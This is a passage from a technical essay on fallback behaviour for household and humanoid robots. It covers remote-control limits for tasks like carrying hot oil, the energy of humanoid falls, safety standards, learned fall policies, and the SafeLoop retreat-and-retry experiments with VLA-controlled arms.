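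To apply the rule to a robot of this kind, developers would go through a chore step by step. Before each step, they would ask whether the robot could still reach an acceptable state by itself if the link failed at the worst moment. For an invented dinner, and assuming that the robot can keep its balance without the link, the answers might be:

| Step | If the link fails halfway | Allowed under remote control? |
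|---|---|---|
| Folding a napkin | The robot stops moving | Yes |
| Carrying an empty mug | It stops and keeps hold of the mug | Yes |
| Putting a knife away | It stops with the blade exposed | Only if nobody can come within reach |
| Carrying a pan of hot oil | It has to put the pan down on a stable, heatproof surface | Only if it can do this by itself |

The robot has to check that a fallback will remain possible before it lifts a pan of hot oil, because no check can solve the problem afterward. If it freezes while holding the pan, somebody has to take the pan from it or keep the family away until the oil cools. If it opens its hand, the oil spills. If it walks back to the stove, it has to keep the pan level and avoid people, using the same model that could not handle the task without help.

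Leaving the pan on the stove may not be acceptable either, because oil on a hot burner can catch fire. Before anyone starts heating the oil, the robot therefore needs to have a way to turn off the burner without the link. This isn't trivial. *Cooking With NEO Beta and Nick DiGiovanni* (Sleeper, 2024) describes how an earlier version of the robot cooked a steak under remote control. It seasoned the meat, flipped it and took it out of the pan, but somebody had to help it turn on the burner.

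1X already keeps NEO away from such tasks. Its chief executive says the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and SMARTmania reports that cooking will be blocked at first. Sleeper explains that NEO should gain experience with safer tasks first. The proposed rule would add the more specific condition that the robot may not carry hot oil, however skilled the expert is, until it can put down the pan and turn off the burner with the remote link cut.

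Developers could test this in an unoccupied kitchen by filling the pan with cold water and cutting the link at random moments. By the 3/r rule, 3,000 cuts without a spill would support a failure rate below one in a thousand, at 95 percent confidence. The test would need the clutter and steam of a real kitchen, and a dummy hand in the way.

### Excluded tasks and the fallback's own limits

Remote help lets a person do what the automation can't, and the rule limits that advantage. Brettin and colleagues accept that, under the rule, remote operation can't extend an automated vehicle's domain without limits. In a home, the rule would often exclude only a step of a chore. The expert could set the table and put the dishes away while a family member moves the pan. But frying is hardly worth delegating if a person has to stand next to the robot the whole time.

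The restriction would limit NEO's training data too. SMARTmania reports that each session with an expert also trains NEO's model. If experts never handle hot pans in customers' homes, the model gets no recordings from those homes that could teach it to put one down. The company would have to collect such recordings in its own kitchens, which are less varied.

A more basic objection is that the fallback system needs an operating domain of its own. It has to work where the ordinary driving system doesn't, and by the paper's own account it would be a Level 4 system, because no driver could take over from it. If it can interpret the construction site well enough to stop safely, it may already have most of what it needs to drive through. If it can't, the car is again in an undefined state.

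The best reply is that stopping requires less than driving. The fallback has to work for perhaps ten seconds, and it doesn't need to interpret traffic cones or a worker's hand signals. This reply is convincing when the task is too difficult for the driving system, but much weaker when the sensors are the problem, since a camera that can't see through heavy rain is no better at finding a place to stop. The proposal therefore suits the construction site better than the rainy highway, where the fallback might need different sensors or a lower speed. Likewise, a robot can safely stop folding a fitted sheet if it doesn't know how, but it can't reliably put down a pan if its camera has steamed up.

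Developers can also reduce what the fallback has to do. In the "free corridor" method from the Technical University of Munich, which both papers discuss, the remote operator sees the path the car would follow if the link failed and has to keep that path clear. If the link fails, the car only has to follow the path and brake. Brettin and colleagues object that a hidden pedestrian can still step into the corridor, and that the method does not help the driver behind.

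A kitchen version might work better, because the robot has no traffic behind it. The expert would keep a heatproof mat free beside the stove, and the robot would store the short movement to the mat before lifting the pan. If the link failed, it would only have to replay that movement. A child could still reach in, so a separate sensor would have to confirm that nobody is within reach before the robot lifts the pan and while it holds it. With one pan, one mat and an empty space around them, the fallback's domain would be small enough to specify and test, but the robot could carry the oil only as far as the mat.

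## Humanoid robots: when cutting power means falling

The table for the invented dinner was written for a robot that can keep its balance while it waits for help. A wheeled robot or an arm bolted to the floor doesn't have to balance, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Switching it off, the oldest safety measure for machines, makes it fall.

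### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical safety of machinery, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from the manual of a company that makes robot arms, lists three categories, and the company's *Glossary* explains what an arm does in each. The last column of this table adds what would happen to a robot on two legs:

| Category | Power | Arm bolted to the floor | Two-legged robot |
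|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed at once | The joints brake as fast as they can, and the arm may leave its path | Falls, stiffly if its joints have brakes and limply if they don't |
| 1 | Removed once the robot has stopped | The arm stops along its path, and then the power goes off | Stands still for a moment, then falls |
| 2 | Kept on | The motors hold the arm in place | Can keep balancing while its battery and controller work |

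All three suit the arm because its base can't tip over. Category 0 works even if the control software has failed. Category 1 is gentler on the machine and whatever it is carrying. In one series of ABB robots, the motors stop the arm and the power goes off after about one second, according to the *Product manual*. Category 2 allows a quick restart.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), also distinguishes stops by purpose. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when a light curtain detects somebody entering the robot's cell. After either stop, an arm standing still with its brakes on is normally harmless.

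A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered. According to *Stop Category*, a page from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, it may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. The rule makes sense for an arm, because a powered motor can start moving again if its controller is faulty, but a category 2 stop is the only kind that keeps a humanoid on its feet.

A Category 1 stop, which cuts power only after the robot has stopped, might prevent a fall if the robot sat down first and counted as stopped only once seated. Sitting down would probably take longer than ABB's one second, and the robot would keep moving after somebody had pressed the button. That would be the wrong response if the person's foot were under the robot's knee.

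### How hard a humanoid falls

The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineering society IEEE. Suppose such a robot's center of mass is 0.9 meters above the floor when it stands and 0.1 meters when it lies flat. With m as its mass, g as the acceleration due to gravity and h as the drop of 0.8 meters, a fall releases

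E = m × g × h = 66 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules

The same robot walking at 1 meter per second has 33 joules of kinetic energy, so the fall involves about 16 times as much energy as walking into someone.

If the robot falls stiffly, like a uniform pole of length L pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), or 6.9 meters per second (25 km/h). That is faster than an object dropped from the same height would land. A fall that starts from a tilt of 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds, which gives a person nearby little time to move away.

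A person under the robot wouldn't absorb all 520 joules, because the floor and the robot's frame would take some of them. But much weaker collisions also hurt. *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports tests with the Unitree G1, a small humanoid that weighs 35 kg. The tests covered walking and arm movements, not falls. When the G1 walked into a force sensor at about 1 meter per second, the force reached about 530 newtons. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts the onset of pain at 220 newtons for the abdomen and 440 for the thigh. The institute expects lighter collisions with the G1 to cause reversible injuries, but warns that larger, heavier humanoids could cause permanent ones.

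Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot (*The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, reprinted in Mint). This is weak evidence of safety because few humanoids work close to people. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to the same article.

### What the IEEE group found

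Prather and Keller's group identifies stability as the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards. Nearly all existing robot safety standards implicitly assume that the robot's base is fixed or stable on its own. An arm with its joints braked and its power off is in a conventional safe state, but a humanoid in the same condition may not be safe. The group recommends assuming that any locked pose is unstable.

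Many standards also require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid that has to stop mid-stride may need to take another step or swing its arms to stay upright, and either movement could hit somebody. The group concludes that developers can't eliminate the hazard of falling and can only reduce the risk.

The group then turns to ISO 21448 because a humanoid, like an automated car, can become unsafe even when every part works as designed, for example by slipping on a wet floor. ISO 10218 typically requires the most important safety functions of industrial robots to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The group considers failures per hour a poor measure of instability and wants developers to analyze functional insufficiencies, as developers of automated vehicles do.

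Universal Robots nevertheless applies performance levels to a function that prevents falls. It suggests that a fall may count as low-severity where people wear protective footwear and there are no children or stairs. Few homes meet those conditions. The company sells fixed arms, so it has an interest in making legged robots look difficult, but its point about severity is reasonable. However, a robot could meet performance level d for component failures and still fall every week on a kitchen floor.

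If the criterion were one fall per million hours, testing it directly under the 3/r rule would require 3 million hours without a fall, or almost three and a half years for 100 robots running continuously. Developers could relax the criterion by estimating how often somebody stands close enough to be hit, but humanoids are still rare in the homes and workplaces where those data would have to be collected.

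The group asks for standard tests that measure stability more quickly. In its examples, testers would push and pull a standing robot, make it walk over slopes and obstacles, and load it with different weights. They would also check its balance while it handles objects or hands something to a person. In a fall recovery test, they would topple the robot and record the impact forces, its recovery time and its final pose.

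These tests would make robots easier to compare, but the group admits that nobody has shown that a robot that passes them will perform well at real work. There are far more combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance than anyone could write tests for. The group therefore also wants a measure of stability that the robot can calculate while it works, including a prediction of whether its next movements will keep it upright. Existing measures mostly describe how stable the robot is now, and that information comes too late if the robot has already started a step it can't finish safely.

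### The standards in preparation

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), an early stage at which committee members comment on the text. Publication is planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, a report on a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are helping to develop the standard.

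Franklin said the project groups robots by whether they can fall when they lose power, because the industry can't easily agree on what a humanoid is. She listed falls after a power loss among the new hazards the standard has to address. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the standard should define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Each manufacturer would then probably decide whether its robot sits, stands or falls.

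The IEEE group's chapter on stability gives a more detailed idea of what some drafters think. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who co-wrote it, also helps lead the US delegation for ISO 25785-1, according to Tech Briefs (2025). The chapter suggests that if a person comes close, the robot could keep both feet on the ground and hold a pose from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. The protected zone could have a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the robot's speed and direction. This is an illustration, not a requirement.

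For the average humanoid, a circle of that size covers about 8.3 square meters, which is most of a small kitchen. Falling away from somebody is also difficult in a crowd, because a robot with people on both sides has no safe direction to fall. Even with only one person nearby, reaching out to hand them a cup shifts the robot's weight toward them.

ISO 25785-1 won't apply to homes, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so it might not cover a humanoid while a remote expert is steering it. For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

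ISO 13482 addresses falling only in general terms. As Prather and Keller quote it, designers have to minimize instability that results from failures or reasonably foreseeable misuse. For details, the standard refers to two wheelchair standards, but wheelchairs don't balance actively or take steps. Fraunhofer IPA reads ISO 13482 as requiring a design that guarantees stability under all circumstances. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out walking robots, and Fraunhofer IPA lists it among the parts of the standard that are hard to apply to humanoids.

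ISO is revising the 12-year-old standard. According to a summary of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed update covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different scenarios of use, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes this omission in the article. Oddly, humanoids among trained adults in factories will get a standard written for robots that can fall, while those in homes with toddlers will depend on a more general document.

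China's humanoid standard adopts the automotive term almost unchanged. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the standard requires a "minimum risk condition" when a robot loses its control link or encounters an unfamiliar situation. The examples are freezing in place and slowly lowering the arms. Both are sensible if the robot can still balance, but a two-legged robot without power can do neither.

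### Learning to fall

Since no controller prevents every fall, several research teams have trained robots to fall with less damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added two learned components to a Unitree G1. A small neural network monitors the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements to predict when a fall is unavoidable. The other component, a controller, then takes over to limit the damage.

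To train the predictor, the team simulated 81,920 walks with disturbances such as pushes, slips, sensor noise and delays. They labeled the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling and the first two thirds of each walk as safe, and left out the part in between because it was unclear whether the robot could still recover. Compared with unprotected falls, the system reduced peak contact force by 68.3 percent and peak joint torque by 78.4 percent. It also prevented 99.3 percent of collisions with fragile parts.

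These large improvements protect the robot, but they may not protect people nearby. During training, Meng and colleagues penalized impacts on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as those on the torso, thighs and elbows. The controller therefore learns to land the robot on its sturdiest parts, which may be the worst parts to land on a child. It also has no camera input, so it can't detect whether anyone is there. Lower contact forces might still help a person underneath, but confirming this would require a separate test with a dummy.

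The warning also comes late, because a stiff robot that is 100 milliseconds from the floor has already tilted by more than 60 degrees, according to the pole calculation. It can still move its arms into position, but it can hardly change the direction of its fall.

Meng and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, but what that means in a home depends on whether the rate applies to each balance check or each walk. If a robot checks its balance 50 times per second and 0.1 percent of the checks give a false alarm, it will throw itself to the floor 180 times per hour. If the rate applies to whole walks, a robot that makes 100 short walks a day will throw itself to the floor at most about once every ten days. Even that is a lot for a machine that weighs as much as an adult. As with cars, how often the robot stops matters as well as how dangerous each stop is.

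A fall that protects the robot can endanger more people. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned in simulation to form a triangle with its arms and spread its legs, which lowers its center of mass and distributes the impact, but the spread legs cover more floor. The IEEE group describes the opposite response, in which a robot curls up to endanger a smaller area.

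Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained a single controller to avoid falls, soften them and stand up again. They started from five recordings of people falling and getting up. During training, they switched off the simulated motors for up to a second at a time so the robot would learn to regain control during a fall. Tests on a real G1 showed that the method works outside simulation.

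It is useful for a humanoid to stand up promptly after tripping over a rug. Standing up after an emergency stop could be dangerous, because somebody may be trapped under the robot or kneeling beside it to help. Under ISO 23793-1, a car may not resume by itself after a minimal risk maneuver, and the same rule would suit humanoids after an emergency stop.

### Where a legged robot could end up

The next table compares four possible end states for the 66 kg robot. The times for kneeling and for setting down a load are rough assumptions:

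| End state | Energy and time | What the robot has to sense | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Constant power until help arrives | Its own tilt and joint positions | Anyone within about a body length if the balance or the power fails |
| Kneeling or sitting | 260 joules for the motors to absorb, in about 2 seconds | Its own posture, and whether the space below is free | Anyone with a hand or foot in the way |
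| Controlled fall | 520 joules released, in about 1 second | Its own tilt, and where people are if it is to avoid them | Anyone within about a body length |
| Setting down the load first, then one of the above | About 100 joules for a 10 kg box lowered by 1 meter, in several seconds | A free, stable surface | People beside that surface, and anyone the delay endangers |

**Standing still** works well if the VLA can't continue the task but the robot's body is fine. When the VLA can't work out how to fold a sheet or the connection to an expert fails, a separate balance controller can keep the robot on its feet. Most functional insufficiencies of the VLA are probably of this kind. But standing drains the battery, and Fraunhofer IPA lists an empty battery among the causes of falls. If standing takes 200 watts, half an hour uses 100 watt-hours.

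**Kneeling or sitting** uses far less energy. Even if the motors need 500 watts for three seconds, they use only about 0.4 watt-hours, a small fraction of what a phone battery stores. A small backup battery could therefore let a robot sit down after its main battery fails. Kneeling also lowers the center of mass, to about 0.5 meters in this example, so a later fall releases only half as much energy. But the knees, the motor electronics and the balance controller all have to work, so a backup battery won't help if a knee has failed.

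A **controlled fall** is the last resort, for when the robot can't stand or sit. According to Mint, Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a failed knee joint and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Falling straight down should endanger a smaller area than toppling over, but the robot would still land on a toddler holding its leg.

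**Setting the load down first** makes sense if the load is more dangerous than a delay. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil should find a place for the pan before it kneels, but it shouldn't go looking for one if its battery is about to fail. If its gripper stays closed without power, the pan will fall with the robot. The robot should therefore check its battery, its joints and the nearest free surface before it lifts the pan.

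The best end state therefore depends on what has gone wrong, as it does for a car that can stop on the shoulder or in its lane. Prather and Keller's group sketches a scale for how robots respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss. At level 0, the power goes off. At level 1, brakes absorb the robot's energy. At level 2, the robot curls up without regard to its surroundings. At level 3, it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state, and a sublevel covers robots that keep enough power in reserve to do this after the main supply fails. At level 4, the robot always moves so that a failure wouldn't endanger anyone nearby.

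Level 3 can fail because it relies on the robot's perception just when something has gone wrong, which is how Cruise's pull-over failed. Level 4 avoids this because the robot prepares for the failure while everything still works, but the robot would have to give up many useful movements, such as leaning over a bed to help somebody out of it. A robot that can reach level 3 should at least be able to curl up instead if its cameras disagree or stop working.

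Manufacturers can also reduce how often a robot has to stop completely. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that humanoids should slow down, change their route or pause when that is enough. This would avoid many risky stops, but an emergency button still has to work when the software that chooses among those responses is the problem.

The simplest solution is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal that they "will not fall". This may be too confident for a robot that reaches far out with a heavy box or drives up to a staircase. Still, a robot with a low, heavy base can usually brake, cut its power and stay upright, so most of the old safety methods work again. It can't climb stairs or cross some rough ground, but in many homes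 that would matter less than a 66-kilogram robot falling over.

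## Retreat instead of stopping: the SafeLoop experiments

A robot on a wide, heavy base stays upright when it brakes, but its arm may stop in an awkward position, such as wedged behind a jar or holding a cup over the edge of the table. Unlike a car in traffic, an arm can often back out the way it came. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts trouble, makes the arm retreat, and then lets the VLA try again.

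### How SafeLoop works

SafeLoop runs alongside a finished VLA and leaves the model unchanged. It consists of a predictor and a controller.

The predictor receives recent camera images and joint positions, the instruction, and the VLA's next proposed movement. It outputs the probabilities of a body hazard and an object hazard, and how soon each would occur. Body hazards are collisions, getting stuck and uncontrolled motion. Object hazards are dropping something, toppling it, or disturbing an object unrelated to the task. A missed grasp counts only as a task failure.

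To train the predictor, the team recorded VLAs at work in simulation. Simple rules marked the hazards using contact forces and object positions, which a simulator knows exactly. For the real robot, people labeled video clips by hand. Hazards are rare, so the team took extra samples from the moments before them. For each moment t and each type of hazard, the predictor learned two values:

p = 1 if a hazard occurs within the next τ steps, otherwise 0

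Δ = min(t* − t, τ) / τ

Here t* is the step at which the next hazard occurs. If τ were 40 steps and a cup fell after 10, p would be 1 and Δ would be 0.25.

About once a second, the controller lets the VLA continue, records the current joint positions as a waypoint, or rolls back. In a rollback, the system picks the stored waypoint with the lowest predicted risk, plans a collision-free path to it, and moves the arm there. The VLA then observes the scene again and generates a new movement, which may avoid the hazard.

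The team first wrote fixed rules for the controller: roll back at high risk, record a waypoint at low risk, and otherwise continue. The controller learned to imitate these rules and then improved through trial and error in simulation, with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for hazards and needless interventions. It therefore has no single rollback threshold that an engineer could look up. A fixed threshold still determines which waypoints count as safe, but Lou and colleagues don't derive it from a tolerable rate of harm, which an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 would require.

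### What the tests found

The simulated tests covered 24 LIBERO tasks with 16 random seeds each, or 384 runs per method. The team compared SafeLoop with a controller trained directly to avoid hazards, without a predictor, and with the failure detector from *SAFE* (2025), followed either by a stop or by backtracking. They also tried their own fixed rules, and a version that asks the VLA for a new movement without retreating first. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs with the VLA π0:

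| Method | Successful runs | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 228 | 80 | 116 |
| New movement without retreat | 232 | 64 | 52 |
| Controller without a predictor | 207 | 27 | 35 |
| SAFE detector, then stop | 216 | 18 | 41 |
| SAFE detector, then backtrack | 223 | 17 | 38 |
| SafeLoop with fixed rules | 224 | 28 | 34 |
| SafeLoop | 229 | 20 | 26 |

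SafeLoop also reduced body hazards from 22.9 to 5.7 percent of runs with OpenVLA-OFT, and from 8.3 to 3.6 percent with π0.5. Lou and colleagues put the overall reduction in hazard cases at roughly 70 percent. Task success hardly changed, because SafeLoop doesn't make the VLA better at its tasks.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated from its counts. If all runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in body hazards would be about 60 to 84 percent for π0 and 19 to 76 percent for π0.5. The 16 runs of each task use similar objects, so the real ranges are probably wider. A large reduction for π0 is still hard to explain by chance.

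The retreat itself seems to matter. Trying a new movement without retreating first left 64 runs with body hazards, compared with 20 for SafeLoop. Lou and colleagues explain that an arm wedged against something often can't escape by trying another movement from the same position.

SafeLoop's advantage over SAFE, the older detector, is much less certain. SafeLoop had 12 fewer runs with object hazards than SAFE with backtracking, but three more with body hazards. A gap of 12 runs would arise by chance about one time in nine. The way steps were counted may also favor SafeLoop, since its retreats don't count toward the step limit, whereas the paper attributes some of SAFE's failures to the extra steps that backtracking takes. The fixed rules also came close to the learned controller, and a manufacturer might reasonably accept a few more hazards in exchange for rules that an auditor can read.

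The team tested folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer on a real two-armed robot, with 25 runs per task. They retrained the predictor on labeled images from the real robot but kept the simulation's controller unchanged. Hazards fell by about 78 percent on average, with similar task success. That estimate is very uncertain with only 75 runs. If, for example, the number of runs with hazards had fallen from 18 to 4, the true reduction could be anywhere from 37 to 92 percent.

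The results also call for caution because, in simulation, the program could directly restore an earlier state if the arm failed to move to the waypoint, which is impossible in a real kitchen. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Its list of hazards also leaves out spills and injuries to people, so the 70 percent reduction in hazards doesn't show that harm fell by the same amount.

### Missed hazards and needless stops

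A monitor that raises an alarm at the slightest risk will miss few hazards but interrupt many runs that would have gone well. Lou and colleagues don't report a rate of false alarms, but they discarded a variant in which the robot halted at every detected risk, and its success rate dropped to nearly zero. π0 alone succeeds in 59.4 percent of runs, so nearly all of those successful runs must have included at least one alarm. At most 51 percent of π0's runs contained a hazard, so at least some of the alarms were false.

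SafeLoop can tolerate many false alarms because a needless retreat usually delays the task by only a few seconds. But if the predictor is poor, even retreats hinder the task. When the team removed the predictor's camera images, task success fell to 42.7 percent, and hazards were still far more common than with the full system.

The *SAFE* detector makes the trade-off more explicit. It calculates a failure score from the VLA's internal features, the numbers inside the model from which it produces a movement. Its developers record how the score develops during successful runs, then set a threshold that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, such as 5 percent, should exceed. If the score crosses the threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones.

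On simulated tasks it had not seen before, the SAFE detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In the SafeLoop tests, stopping at SAFE's alarms reduced π0's successes from 228 to 216, and 41 runs still had an object hazard. Lou and colleagues found that the score often rose only after the object had fallen.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether it pays to act on such alarms. They built a monitor in the style of SAFE and set it to interrupt 5 percent of successful runs, but on new data it interrupted 26.5 percent. They also derived how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm makes it stop and start over. In simplified form:

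f* = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

Here f* is the highest rate of false alarms among successful runs at which a monitor still breaks even, and p is the share of runs that fail. Savings and losses are measured in resets, and a normal run counts as 0.1. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7 percent of runs. A simple monitor that checks whether the arm is still moving saved about 0.08 resets per failure by ending hopeless runs early, but each false alarm lost about 1.24 resets. The monitor would therefore break even with false alarms in only 1.0 percent of successful runs, but it raised them in 7.25 percent. Even for a perfect detector of failures, the break-even rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 percent across the two VLAs tested.

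This calculation includes time and resets but not injuries. If every alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the tolerable rate in the example would rise from 1 to about 11 percent, and the monitor would be worth using. The alarm threshold should vary by task. A scald is much worse than a reset, so a robot carrying boiling water should tolerate far more needless stops than a robot sorting toys.

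An alarm also has to come early enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored simulated robots to saved moments and reran them from there, in 128,340 branches altogether. Where they could make the comparison, every monitor gave more than half of its alarms after the last moment when the VLA still had a reasonable chance of succeeding by itself. Randomly timed alarms often came too late as well, because many runs were lost early.

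*CheckVLA* (2026), which repairs a VLA's planned movements, shows a similar pattern. Reviewers attributed 31.4 percent of 140 remaining failures to missed or late alarms and only 5.0 percent to needless interventions. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes needless interventions that did no harm. Early alarms don't guarantee a good outcome. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites a study that predicted a VLA's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success.

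Robots can also share control with a person. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends a user's commands with those of a VLA. In a study with 14 people, this raised success on a real robot to as much as 77.4 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the VLA alone and 34.5 percent for people controlling the robot alone. But users had to intervene 45 percent of the time. *Assistron* (2026) instead hands over control when the VLA is about to grasp or release something. Both methods suit a user who wants to operate the robot, but neither provides a fallback for a robot working alone in a kitchen.

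### Four moments at a kitchen table

Whether retreat is a good fallback depends on what the arm is doing. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) attributes the dangers of a household robot to three sources, which are its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. SafeLoop's predictor covers only the first two.

The next table applies four possible responses to an arm on a stable base. Stopping means that the arm brakes and loses power, while holding means that the motors keep the arm and gripper in position:

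| Moment | Stopping | Holding | Retreating | Setting down | Least risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a glass | Safe | Safe | Safe if the path is clear | Nothing to set down | Holding, or a checked retreat to try again |
| Gripping a raised glass | The grip may loosen | Safe while the grip is firm | The glass may hit something | Safe on a free surface | Setting down |
| Pouring water | Water keeps flowing | Water keeps flowing | Water lands beside the glass | Water spills on the way | Turning the jug upright, then setting down |
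| Touching a person | May keep a hand pinned | May keep a hand pinned | May drag or pinch | Moves the arm too soon | Stopping, then releasing the pressure |

**Before contact**, an empty arm that stands still endangers hardly anyone, so holding is enough if the robot is going to wait for help. If it is going to continue working, retreat has an advantage. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a VLA that carries an object past a charged battery. A filter blocked any movement that would bring the object close to both terminals, where a conductive object could cause a short circuit. They ran 192 episodes with each response:

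| Response to a blocked movement | Task success | Episodes with a hazard | Steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest possible correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |

Holding blocked ten times as many steps as retreat, probably because the arm stayed in place while the VLA kept outputting the same forbidden movement. The smallest correction kept the arm moving but left it near the danger. Holding and retreat differed in hazards by only four episodes, so task success is the main argument for retreat.

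An arm gripping a glass has a different shape than it had on the way in. If the empty gripper passed 5 centimeters above a sugar bowl, a glass that hangs 10 centimeters below the gripper will hit the bowl on the way back along the same path. A child may also have reached into the space behind the arm, or the arm may have knocked over a bottle there. SafeLoop checks its path for collisions, but the check covers only known obstacles and relies on an assumed size for the load. In one test by Cao and colleagues, errors in that assumed size, typically 10 millimeters, raised the share of episodes with a hazard from 1.6 to 12.0 percent.

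Lou and colleagues don't explain what the gripper does during a rollback. The gripper was open at any waypoint from before the grasp, so if it returned to its old position along with the arm, it would drop the glass.

Setting the glass down avoids these problems if there is a free surface below. *SafeManip* (2026), a robot safety benchmark, checks that a placed object rests on a suitable support, is almost motionless, and is more than a centimeter clear of the gripper. If the glass is already slipping, the robot should lower and release it before making any large movement. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) includes a similar rule for unstable grasps.

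Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed script in which the arm pauses, lowers and releases whatever it is holding, and retracts. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, 33 had at least one moment from which the script gave the robot a good chance of finishing, compared with 14 if the VLA continued. With π0.5 the count was 25 of 55 failures either way, and with a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT the script did worse than continuing. These figures concern task success, but they suggest that no single recovery movement suits every robot.

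If there is no free surface, the robot can hold the glass until somebody takes it. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) let go when a person pulled with 3 newtons of force. It also opened its gripper after 10 seconds without a sufficient pull. This was safe only because the object could rest on the gripper's large base, whereas a wine glass would fall.

Stopping the arm while it pours is dangerous because the water keeps flowing. At 50 milliliters per second, a glass with room for 100 more milliliters overflows after two seconds. Retreating directly also spills water, since the spout leaves the glass while the jug is still pouring. The robot should first turn the jug upright above the glass and then set it down. Developers could build this into a rollback by always recording a waypoint just before the jug tilts and making the robot return to it first.

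The turn into a retreat has to be gentle. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) cites a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop therefore needs an alarm at least 0.14 seconds earlier, and a predictor can't determine when to raise it without information about whether the container is full.

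**While touching a person**, the robot has to react much faster than SafeLoop can. The controller makes one decision per second, and an arm moving at 25 centimeters per second travels 25 centimeters in that time. A force sensor can trigger a stop sooner. In a simulation in *Self-Building Labs* (2026), a robot finger pressed against a drawer at 1 millimeter per second, and a change in force of 3 newtons triggered a stop. The stop took effect 0.2 seconds later and limited the force to 7.0 newtons, compared with 20.1 newtons without it. The force rose by 4 newtons during the delay, which is the stiffness of the contact (20 newtons per millimeter) times the speed and the delay. At 100 millimeters per second, the same delay would add 400 newtons. People are softer than drawers, but the example shows why an arm near people has to move slowly.

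After the stop, the robot needs the contact check that Cruise's car lacked. If the arm only bumped into somebody's shoulder, retracing its path will probably move it away from them. If it is still pressing on them or has caught their sleeve, it can reduce its motor force so that the person can push it away. It should set down any glass it is holding only once the person is free.

### Retreat and the minimal risk maneuver

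Like a minimal risk maneuver, SafeLoop's rollback automatically interrupts the normal function and moves the machine to a state with less risk. The separate predictor also helps because the robot doesn't have to rely on the VLA to detect its own mistakes. But the same predictor determines both when to retreat and which positions are safe to retreat to. If it can't detect a transparent glass behind the arm, it may record a waypoint there and later choose it as the destination.

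The largest difference is that a minimal risk condition ends the trip, whereas SafeLoop sends the arm back to work immediately after a retreat, with the same VLA and instruction. The retreat is therefore closer to an evasive maneuver during normal driving than to a fallback.

Trying again also gives the robot another chance to cause harm. Suppose each attempt has a 50 percent chance of going well, a 45 percent chance of ending in an alarm and a retreat, and a 5 percent chance of causing harm before any alarm:

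| Rule | Task finished | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| End the task at the first alarm | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Allow one retry | 72.5% | 7.3% |
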